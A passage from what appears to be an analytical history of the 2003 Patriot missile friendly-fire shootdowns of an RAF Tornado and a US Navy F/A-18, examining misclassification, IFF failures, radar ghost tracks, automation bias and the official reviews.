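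In the simplest tasks, each fact arrives once, correctly and from a known source. In a noisy room, the same report may arrive several times, and recency makes this repetition more dangerous. In the worked example, the crew's belief had fallen to 0.32 after a friendly cue. If the crew then hears a single hostile report of strength 0.6 three times and treats each as new, its belief rises to 0.73, 0.89 and then 0.96. A Bayesian who made the same counting mistake would be misled too, but in the model the earlier evidence has also lost most of its effect on the crew's belief by then.

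Teammates might correct an individual's error or spread it. The two-person teams at Fort Bliss still showed order effects, so adding a second trained person does not always prevent them. The TADMUS teams were larger and talked constantly, but those experiments did not vary the order of the evidence. None of these studies gave a full watch team a false first identification under realistic noise and measured how long the team kept it. The closest evidence is an observation from the TADMUS baseline tests that some experienced officers never abandoned their first assessment.

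Recency, the tendency to give later evidence more weight, appeared in officers as well as students and persisted after practice with feedback, so training and experience offer limited protection. It is reasonable to expect order effects in combat too, but whether earlier or later evidence has more influence depends on whether the crew can explain the latest cue away. Before blaming the first label, an investigator therefore has to find out how the crew interpreted the evidence that came after it.

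## The Tornado shot down on 23 March 2003: a computer's classification accepted

In Kuwait on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed ZG710, a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A strike jet, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The jet was the second of a pair returning from a raid near Baghdad. Its wrong label came from a computer, unlike the one on Iran Air 655, which came from people. The soldiers at the console had about a minute to decide whether to act on the computer's classification.

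The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and shared information with them. It had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. It timed the loss at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so sources differ on the date.

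Main had just begun his descent towards Ali Al Salem, his base in Kuwait, and was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire on such a missile in self-defence, and they did. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

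*Blue On Blue*, an earlier CBS television investigation (Riggs, 2004), described the symbol differently, citing Army sources who said the radar had shown an enemy cruise missile. The Board's version is more reliable because the Board had access to the witnesses.

### How a descending jet met the criteria for a missile

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by comparing a track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. These included the lack of an IFF reply, because missiles do not send one. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system's analysis included speed, range, height and angle of descent. The Ministry of Defence did not publish the thresholds.

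The criteria were broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), explains that the Army stations Patriot units in many countries and needs them to recognise missiles that fly in different ways. Criteria broad enough to cover all of these missiles can also match a jet's flight path.

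ZG710 did so as it began its descent. McCarthy describes its approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until near the airfield and then dives towards the runway. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the aircraft was descending rapidly from 23,000 feet, so it had lost about 5,000 feet when the missile struck. The descent alone would not have been enough to cause the classification. The Board concluded that a reply in Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode, would have prevented it.

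A friendly aircraft would rarely both lose its IFF and descend towards a battery like a missile, but McCarthy cites a Defense Science Board count of 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. If one flight in 10,000 had met both conditions, the computers would have classified about four friendly aircraft as missiles. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, so every warning of an anti-radiation missile would have been false.

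The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. With narrower criteria, however, a battery might fail to recognise a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. On the third day of the air campaign, planners could not know that Iraq would fire no anti-radiation missiles. But Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational testing had revealed the danger of confusing aircraft with such missiles, and that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

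### What the crew could check, and how long they had

The Board wrote that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", and The Times also gave 60 seconds. The Cove also gives about one minute for the decision, but states that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The three minutes cover more than the decision, so the two figures don't strictly conflict.

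However, the three-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the descent. The Board found that the aircraft met the criteria as it began to descend, and that it had only just begun descending when the missile hit. Losing 5,000 feet in three minutes is a descent of about 1,700 feet a minute, which is slow for a jet that was reportedly descending fast. The Cove cites no source for its three minutes, so the Board's one minute is the better estimate of how long the crew had.

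The reported distances don't help settle the timing. The Times placed the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. That implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) gives 16 miles as the distance to the airbase, which may be where The Times's figure came from. Sources also disagree about where the battery was. The Times puts it on the border with Iraq and McCarthy puts it near Camp Doha, while the Board's summary gives no site.

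The only check the crew are known to have made was the IFF query, which could hardly have corrected the error. The computer had already counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile, and a second query to the same failed transponder was bound to go unanswered too. To a crew who didn't know this, the second missing reply would have seemed to confirm the missile symbol, although it added almost no evidence.

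Better evidence was available elsewhere, but the battery was operating autonomously. By this the Board meant that the battery had no direct links to its battalion headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. According to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), the battery had arrived in Kuwait only a month earlier. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy judged this relay too slow for the crew to ask about the track before they had to decide.

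A data link could have shown the crew what other units had identified and where friendly aircraft were supposed to fly. The Cove adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew who knew a friendly jet was returning to base, and expected a second aircraft close to it, would have had good reason to doubt the missile symbol.

The crew may also have had useful evidence at their own console. Riggs describes a button that brings up more data on a track, including whether it is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The Board doesn't mention in its summary whether anyone used it. Even if someone did, the crew could have concluded little from the speed without knowing how fast an Iraqi anti-radiation missile would fly, and they had trained on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones.

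### The RAF Board's contributory factors

The Board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them. It was more definite about the effect of some than of others.

| Factor | What the Board found | Its view of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles worldwide and were too broad for Iraq | The Tornado's descent met them |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | They allowed the crew to fire in self-defence |
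| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | A delay would probably have led to reclassification |
| Autonomous operation | The crew lacked the wider air picture | With it, they would have been more likely to recognise a friend |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode I codes loaded | This made the accident more probable |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | A Mode IV reply would have prevented the engagement |
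| Routing and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions and missile arcs | The aircraft might have taken another route |
| Instructions | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | No specific effect stated |

The Board was most definite about the Tornado's IFF. Ground crew had checked Mode IV before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and investigators found that some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

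Riggs reported that the first account to reach another Patriot battery had blamed the two airmen, and that published news stories said they had failed to switch the IFF on. The Board rejected this explanation. It found evidence that Williams had checked the switches at the proper times and concluded that he had not turned the system off, deliberately or by accident. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure.

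The argument that the Mode I codes would have helped is weaker than the table suggests. Mode I was an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, and McCarthy argues that it would have given the battery a second check when Mode IV failed. But UPI described the fault as a complete power failure of the IFF. If so, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode I either. Loading the codes could have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode IV.

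The Tornado's route should also have protected it. Patriot units distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy ones partly by IFF and partly by safe air corridors, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The Tornado was following its published procedures, but they took it within range of a battery that had no data link to display those procedures.

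The Board's finding on training is the most relevant to the crew's acceptance of the computer's classification. The Board called the crew fully trained, but found that they had not practised recognising false alarms. At the inquest in October 2006, the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable". He said that the crew's training had been inadequate, and he criticised the decision to place an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path. The Board and the coroner disagreed about training less than their words suggest, because a crew can complete a course that does not cover everything they will need.

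Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have greatly reduced the risk, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the system. The Board's point about delay is a partial answer, since a crew needs no extra information to wait for the flight path to change. But a crew that waits must accept the danger that the missile is real and aimed at its own radar. Few crews would take that risk unless someone had taught them that such warnings could be false.

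### "Perceived self-defense" and the question of negligence

US Central Command, which ran the war, announced its own conclusion when the Board's summary came out in May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Central Command's investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command said that the Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder failed.

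The Board also found that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it questioned whether the rules were good enough. Five of its eight factors concern the Patriot's software, its crew or the way the Army used it. Central Command announced a single cause, a fault in the British aircraft. That fault was necessary for this shootdown, but it doesn't explain why the Patriot classified a friendly jet with a broken transponder as a missile instead of an unidentified aircraft.

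Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who announced the Board's findings to Parliament, said instead that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. He listed the failed IFF among the contributory factors.

A finding of no negligence means the crew met the standard expected of them, but doesn't settle whether that standard was safe. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, calls the shot a permissible act of self-defence by a crew who did as they had learned to do. He also faults the Army for naively trusting automation and preparing its crews badly to oversee it. On this view, clearing the crew strengthens the case against the people who wrote the criteria, the rules and the training.

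### A control-loop reading

McCarthy's thesis tries to explain why each person's decision seemed reasonable at the time. It uses an accident model called STAMP, which his supervisor, Nancy Leveson, developed at MIT. In STAMP, a controller sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. The controller may be a person, a headquarters or a piece of software, and it acts on a model of the process it controls. Accidents happen most often when the controller's model no longer matches the process, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

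McCarthy starts with the aircraft and the battery, then moves up through the battalion, the air wing, and the land and air commands to the combined headquarters. At each level he asks which safety requirement failed, what information people had and what they believed. The beliefs he identifies have much in common.

| Level | What people there believed, according to McCarthy | What was wrong with it |
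|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Mode IV would be enough to identify friendly aircraft | A friendly aircraft could not answer |
| Tornado crew | Their IFF was working | It had failed without a warning |
| RAF air wing | The ground check was sufficient, and somebody would report a later fault to the pilots | Nobody reported one |
| Battalion headquarters | A battery without a data link could still recognise friends by IFF (possibly) | The battery depended on one IFF mode |
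| Combined headquarters | Ground checks would ensure that IFF worked | They could not catch a fault that began in flight |

People at five levels relied on IFF, and none of them was told that it had failed on ZG710. According to UPI, radar units that had tracked the raid later reported that the aircraft's IFF had not worked once it was airborne. McCarthy could not explain why nobody had raised this before the aircraft tried to land, and he called for an investigation. The RAF's commander-in-chief had already recommended a query and reply between every aircraft and a controller after take-off, which would have revealed the failure.

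McCarthy also distinguishes preparation from the final minute. The voice relay was too slow for a question about an approaching track, but the battalion could have used it beforehand to pass on narrower missile criteria, which the crew could have typed in by hand. Somebody had also deliberately let the battery operate without its communications equipment, because the troops nearby needed protection from missiles. These earlier decisions left the crew with little information for identifying the Tornado.

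The thesis relies on the Board's summary and the Defense Science Board's review for its facts, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. McCarthy infers several of the beliefs from what the headquarters did. He also looks for a failure at every level without weighing the failures against each other, so his method is better for finding possible remedies than for dividing blame. The thesis's main contribution is to show that people far beyond the battery shared the belief behind the missile symbol, that a friendly aircraft would answer.

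### A firing rule, trust in the machine, or anchoring

The label led to the shooting most clearly through the firing rule. Once the computer classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could engage it in self-defence. The Cove states that the battery was under "weapons tight". Under that order, the crew could not have engaged the same silent track if it had been labelled "unknown aircraft", unless its behaviour showed it to be a threat.

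Later Patriot procedures still treated aircraft and anti-radiation missiles differently. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes an Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may use automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. A jet that the computer mistakes for such a missile therefore loses the protection of the manual-mode requirement.

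There is no sign that the label distorted what the crew saw. They read the symbol correctly, and nobody has reported that they misheard or misremembered the data the way the Vincennes crew did.

It is harder to justify calling the case anchoring, because the crew had almost no later evidence to underrate. The only later evidence they are known to have had was that their IFF query got no reply, which was consistent with a missile. A change in the flight path would have been evidence against a missile, but none had appeared when they fired. The Board thought the computer would probably have dropped its first classification if the crew had waited.

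The Tornado would probably have survived if the same data had first been labelled differently. That is usually a sign of anchoring, but it would be equally true of an unbiased crew following a rule that permitted fire at missiles and not at unknown aircraft. So although the outcome depended on the label, this does not show that the label affected anyone's judgement.

Automation bias is a more common explanation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, apply it to both fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They point out that people made the final decision to fire but trusted incorrect signals from the system, and cite Army investigators who found uncritical trust in the system throughout the Patriot community. The Board's account of the training supports this explanation for the Tornado shootdown.

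How well the diagnosis of automation bias fits the crew depends on the definition. The *Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Given what is now known about the computer's criteria, the crew certainly relied on it too much. But they had little information that contradicted it, unless they had seen a speed that no missile would fly at or knew that friendly aircraft were due on that path. Without that information, they were trusting their only source, as their instructors had taught them to.

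The people who set up the battery were better placed to question that trust. Testing had already shown that the system could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. Before the war, the Army could have told its crews how reliable the classification was and warned them that the symbol for such a missile might be an aircraft. A similar briefing on reliability helped the subjects in the study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands.

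## The Navy F/A-18 and the Air Force F-16: false missile tracks in 2003

Ten days after the Tornado shootdown, Patriot missiles destroyed another friendly jet. Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying his F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. He radioed that he had seen two missiles launch and died six seconds later, according to UPI (2003). MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported that both missiles were PAC-3s, a new type of Patriot that destroys its target by hitting it directly. The other F/A-18 in the pair returned safely.

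The soldiers who shot down the Navy F/A-18 thought they had hit an Iraqi ballistic missile. US Central Command took 20 months to release a summary of its investigation. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary didn't explain how operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

There may be no second-by-second record of the shootdown like the one the Vincennes tapes provided. Riggs, a television reporter who had spent the weeks before the invasion with the battalion involved, reported that none of its data recorders was working. He had left the unit before the shootdown, and his account of that night comes from unnamed Army sources.

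### How a missile can appear where there is none

False missiles had appeared on Patriot screens hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). Soldiers told Riggs they had never seen anything like them before Kuwait. A trainer sent to the battalion by Raytheon, the manufacturer, could not make the system reproduce them for practice. But *False Alarms and False Targets*, a U.S. Department of Defense history of the 1991 war, also records false targets on Patriot radars.

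A computer can label a real aircraft as a missile, as happened with the Tornado. It can also create a track where nothing is flying when batteries are close together. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* describes how two similar radars in the same operating mode can produce such a "ghost" from one real target.

A radar measures distance by timing. It sends out a pulse, waits for the echo, and multiplies half the waiting time by the speed of light, c. Now suppose a neighbouring radar sends its own pulse a short time dt later. That pulse also bounces off the aircraft, and some of it reaches the first radar, which takes it for an echo of its own pulse. The aircraft then seems to be at the wrong distance, and the error is:

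(c × dt + dR) / 2

Here dR is how much farther the aircraft is from the neighbouring radar than from the first one. Light travels 30 kilometres in 100 microseconds. If the neighbour's pulse leaves that much late and dR is 10 kilometres, the ghost appears 20 kilometres beyond the real aircraft, in the same direction.

The ghost can also seem to move very fast. If the gap between the two radars' pulses shrank by seven microseconds every second, the ghost would approach the first radar about one kilometre per second faster than the aircraft. That difference is roughly three times the speed of sound, about as fast as the Iraqi missiles flew.

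Postol called this an informed guess, but the Army suspected something similar. The command in charge of Patriot wrote in its history of the war that the large amount of electronic equipment had caused signals to interfere with one another. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the command thought the interference could have contributed to the loss of the American jet.

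The sources disagree about whether the missile symbol was attached to White's own jet or to a false track. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, he wrote that radar interference had produced a false track. In this account, the PAC-3 switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no ballistic missile, and found White's jet instead.

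The unofficial accounts support both versions. Riggs's sources described two tracks at the battalion's command post, one marked as a missile and the other as unknown. The unknown track seems to have been the other F/A-18. One track for each jet fits misclassification better, because a ghost should have left White's jet on the screen as a third track. But Postol told MIT Technology Review that the Patriot missiles had made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets, which fits missiles fired at a ghost.

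Whether the symbol was on White's jet or on a ghost track affects which checks could have saved him. The crew could have called up the track's speed, but according to Riggs the missiles had been launched before anyone checked. If the symbol was on White's jet, its speed would probably have exposed the error. If it was on a ghost track, the speed could have been false too, and an IFF query would have been sent where there was no aircraft.

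### Why agreement between batteries was weak evidence

According to a Central Command summary quoted by the Washington Post, one Patriot battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the battalion's command post, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected what appeared to be a missile, and its crew concluded that they and the unit they were protecting were the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to the summary.

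On the Vincennes, several men had repeated one man's reading, whereas each Patriot battery had its own radar. The batteries' agreement was still weaker evidence than it looked, because they ran similar software, and a jet that looked like a missile to one could easily look like a missile to another. Interference between radars also affects more than one of them at a time. John Pike, who runs the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that so much input could confuse the computer.

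A matching track on a neighbouring battery's screen is strong evidence of a real missile only if false tracks rarely appear on both screens. Suppose, for illustration, that over the whole war the screens showed 200 false missiles and 23 real ones, so the odds that any one symbol was real were about 1 to 9. A real missile would nearly always appear on both screens. If false tracks were independent, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of also appearing on the neighbour's screen, a match would raise the odds to about 115 to 1. If a shared cause made half of all false tracks appear on both screens, a match would raise the odds only to about 1 to 4.

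A crew that assumed independence would thus be almost certain of a missile that was probably not there. Nobody knows the real figures, but a second misidentification that night suggests a shared cause. About 100 miles to the south, according to Riggs, Alpha Battery's screen changed the symbol for the other F/A-18 in the formation from "unknown" to a ballistic missile.

Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they were farther from the front and had more time, so they waited to look at the flight data more closely and did not fire. Their restraint shows that a crew with time to check could avoid acting on the missile label, and it suggests that the data in this case revealed the error.

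### From "ready" to launch

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a second look at any track before the system could engage it. Launchers on standby would not fire, but the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system would fire without further orders once somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

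On 2 April the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report, quotes the official summary as stating that the command post ordered the targeted battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were launched. In the Washington Post's shorter version, the command post ordered the launch itself, not a change in launcher status. The table compares the accounts.

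| | Central Command's summary | Riggs, from Army sources | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile symbol | Two batteries and the command post took the jet for a missile | Several batteries tracked it, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery | A false track from radar interference |
| Order | Targeted battery to "launch status" | Launchers up to "operate" | Launchers to "ready" |
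| Cause of the launch | Staff had to launch quickly; somebody broke the procedures for obtaining launch status | The order started an automated sequence | The battery was in automatic mode, and the director had not meant to fire |
| Discipline | None warranted | Not covered | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director |

All three accounts support the claim that an order about the launchers' status came just before the launch. The evidence for the automatic sequence comes from Riggs and Hawley, whose accounts agree although they were published 13 years apart. Hawley read the inquiry documents in 2004 and interviewed people at Fort Bliss. Only he reports that standby was a precaution adopted after the Tornado shootdown and that the director did not intend to fire.

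That last point is the hardest to accept in full. In the official version, the staff believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests they intended to fire. Riggs's sources also described euphoria in the battery and the battalion when the target disappeared, and people don't react that way to a launch they think was a mistake. The director may have meant to keep one more decision for himself and still have been seconds away from making it. In that case, an order to fire would have followed anyway unless somebody had looked at the track data first.

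If Hawley is right, however, the launch came from a setting on the battery's computer, not from a human decision. The director had accepted that the track was probably a missile but had not decided to engage it. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the crew chose to fire under a rule that allowed it.

The Army board faulted the director, finding that he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. UPI describes an override that can destroy a Patriot missile in flight. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias, and the short time available supports him. The missiles were in flight for only seconds, and to stop them the director would have had to reject a track that several radars seemed to confirm and that pointed at his own soldiers.

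### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

An American pilot fired on a Patriot battery on 24 March, the day after the Tornado shootdown and nine days before White's death. FlightGlobal and UPI date the incident to 25 March. But Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that a Central Command spokesman, speaking on Tuesday 25 March, described it as Monday's incident, and an unnamed defence official also told AFP that it had happened on Monday. The later date probably comes from the day of the announcement.

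The Patriot battery was about 30 miles south of Najaf. Its radar locked on to an Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which hit the radar. Nobody was hurt. The radar stood some distance from the main battery, an official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and it had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery apparently "prepared to fire".

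An American anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot one day after a Patriot computer had mistaken a jet for such a missile.

The pilot's mistake resembled the missile crews'. He had one strong cue, a radar tracking his aircraft, and a ready explanation for it, because he was over enemy territory where Iraqi missile radars might be operating. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that he believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The Air Force also maintained that he did not know the radar was American, according to *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a Trench Art article that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war.

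Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot who did not regret the result. He said that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and now had one radar fewer to do it with. The remark shows that some aircrews by then saw Patriot as a threat. It may not have come from the pilot who fired, so it doesn't show that he knew what he was shooting at.

The F-16 pilot's case differs from the Patriot crews' because White's jet was no danger to anyone, whereas the Patriot may well have been about to shoot the F-16 down. If so, the pilot was right that the radar threatened him and wrong only about whose it was. Other pilots responded to Patriot locks by dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring hard and calling the radar planes to have the lock broken. It is unclear from these accounts how close the battery was to firing, and so whether the F-16 pilot had time to do the same.

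### What the crews knew about the Tornado

According to Riggs, the first news of the Tornado shootdown to reach Echo Battery, which fired on White, blamed the two dead airmen. A crew that believed this would have learned that pilots sometimes forget their IFF, but not that a Patriot computer could misidentify a friendly jet as a missile.

Before the war, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching a missile symbol when a Raytheon employee burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion's captain on watch wrote daily reports about false tracks, and its commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. So the unit knew that friendly aircraft could appear as missiles, but not how to tell false missile tracks from real ones.

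A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. This information might have helped units in Kuwait, but the Army did not pass it on to them. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists the failure to share information about such anomalies between Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan among the lessons of the war.

The crew's experience with false tracks may even have made the mistake more likely. Riggs's sources said the symbol on 2 April did not resemble any false track they had seen, because several batteries were tracking it and it had a launch point and an impact point. Soldiers used to doubtful-looking false tracks would have had more reason to trust one that looked convincing. This is an inference, but it fits the growing confidence that Central Command described.

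After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered launchers onto standby and revised the rules for firing. Group Captain Simon Dobb, a British commander, told his crews that there was now "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported. But the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and in White's case the label was "ballistic missile". A stricter rule for firing on anti-radiation missiles would not have protected an aircraft mistaken for a ballistic missile. The standby order covered both, but it relied on the command post knowing that bringing launchers to "ready" would cause them to fire.

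The most direct warning about automatic mode came on the war's third day. Some 12 hours before the Tornado shootdown, a battery "auto engaged a spurious track", and the missile launched before the crew could override it, according to a log quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*. The missile hit nobody, so the problem may have seemed to be just wasted ammunition. But if Hawley's later account is right, firing at a false track is much more dangerous than it seems, because the missile may home in on a real aircraft nearby.

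Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the Army should have stood the system down until it understood the first shootdown. That would have saved White, but it would also have left troops without protection from missiles that intelligence officers expected to carry chemical warheads. A narrower remedy was to take the batteries out of automatic mode. After 2 April, commanders stopped crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic, according to Trench Art. Hawley reports that the Air Force also barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence.

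### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot's task in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, asked UPI why Patriots were targeting any aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft had taken off during the war. But the crews did not think they were targeting aircraft. An order never to fire at aircraft would not have saved White, because everyone involved thought his plane was a missile.

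In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board described this as 4,000 friends to each enemy, though the figures give about 4,600. Iraq fired more missiles than Patriot engaged. The Army's history counted at least 23, including cruise missiles, which lowers the ratio to about 1,800 to 1. At either ratio, even a rare error would produce many false missiles. If one sortie in 1,000 had appeared on a screen as a missile, there would have been 41 false missiles compared with 23 real ones.

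Training and intelligence led the crews to expect missiles. In a briefing quoted by Government Executive, the Army admitted that for 12 years it had trained Patriot's tactical control officers mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Before the war, the battalion's intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala, where White died. Expectancy is therefore a strong explanation. The crews knew the sky was full of friendly jets, and their screens showed friendly aircraft in the area, but they had prepared for missiles and the computer showed them a missile.

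The ratio alone doesn't prove that they should have doubted the symbol. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, destroying ballistic missiles in nine and friendly jets in two. The count seems to leave out the missile fired at nothing on the third day. Even so, most of the tracks crews fired on were real missiles, although most of the missile symbols on their screens probably were not. Crews were rejecting a great many false tracks, and the one they failed to reject was unusually convincing.

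Waiting longer before firing would have been risky. A 1995 simulation study reported by UPI found that waiting 60 seconds after detecting an aircraft would reduce friendly fire by Patriot crews by 86 per cent without letting any more enemy aircraft through. The delay helps because friendly aircraft that stray from their route usually return to it sooner than enemy aircraft do. But missiles leave much less time. Iraq's short-range FROG-7 left about 90 seconds for both detection and engagement, according to the Arms Control Association, so a minute's wait would have used up most of it. When the computer classified an aircraft as a missile, the crew therefore also lost the time in which they might have discovered the error.

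The day after White's death, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and were authorized to fire on their own. According to Riggs's sources, they no longer trusted the system and did nothing, and the tracks were thought to be friendly aircraft.

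## What the reviews of Patriot blamed: automation, training and identification equipment

In the two years after the shootdowns, several review groups asked why Patriot crews had trusted their screens and why the screens had shown friendly jets as missiles.

The Army's Center for Lessons Learned produced a briefing within months. The Defense Science Board ran a task force from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a summary in January 2005. In October 2004 an Army Research Laboratory team led by Hawley reported to Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school. An Army board of inquiry had already investigated both fatal shootdowns. Its report is classified, but Hawley quotes from it.

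These groups agreed on much, but they did not work independently. Hawley's team read the board of inquiry's documents, and the Defense Science Board heard briefings on several of the same investigations. Colonel Rob Jassey, who was responsible for Patriot at the Army's training command, briefed the Defense Science Board twice. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that he later asked the laboratory to extend its work.

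### Two engagements in eleven

The laboratory began its assessment because Vane considered Patriot's record unacceptable. American units had destroyed a friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

The 18 per cent figure is the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The risk per friendly flight was far smaller, at two in 41,000, or about one in 20,000. The 18 per cent also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired enough for 90 successful engagements instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2 per cent of the total, even though Patriot would have been no better at recognising a jet.

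Eleven engagements are also too few to measure an error rate reliably. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for two in eleven runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. For the risk per flight, it runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000. Even these ranges assume that conditions stayed the same, but commanders changed the firing rules and launcher settings between the two shootdowns. It would also prove little if Patriot hit no friendly aircraft in the next war. If the error rate were still 18 per cent, there would be an 11 per cent chance of that result in 11 engagements.

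Sources disagree on the count. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a summary of a "60 Minutes" report, gives three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. The third was probably the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. Adding the missile that a battery launched at a false track on the war's third day would make the figure two in 12. In 2017 Hawley described all 11 as ballistic-missile engagements, but the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

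Two shootdowns were reason enough to investigate, but the 18 per cent figure is weaker evidence of how Patriot's labelling worked than the hundreds of false tracks that soldiers saw in Kuwait and the misclassified tracks in tests before the war.

### Unreliable identification and isolated batteries

The Army's briefing concentrated on identification. According to Government Executive, it described electronic identification as having "low reliability", and exercises in the region had already shown that crews could positively identify too few aircraft. One cause was that transponders became overloaded when too many units queried them at once, so a query could fail even when nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

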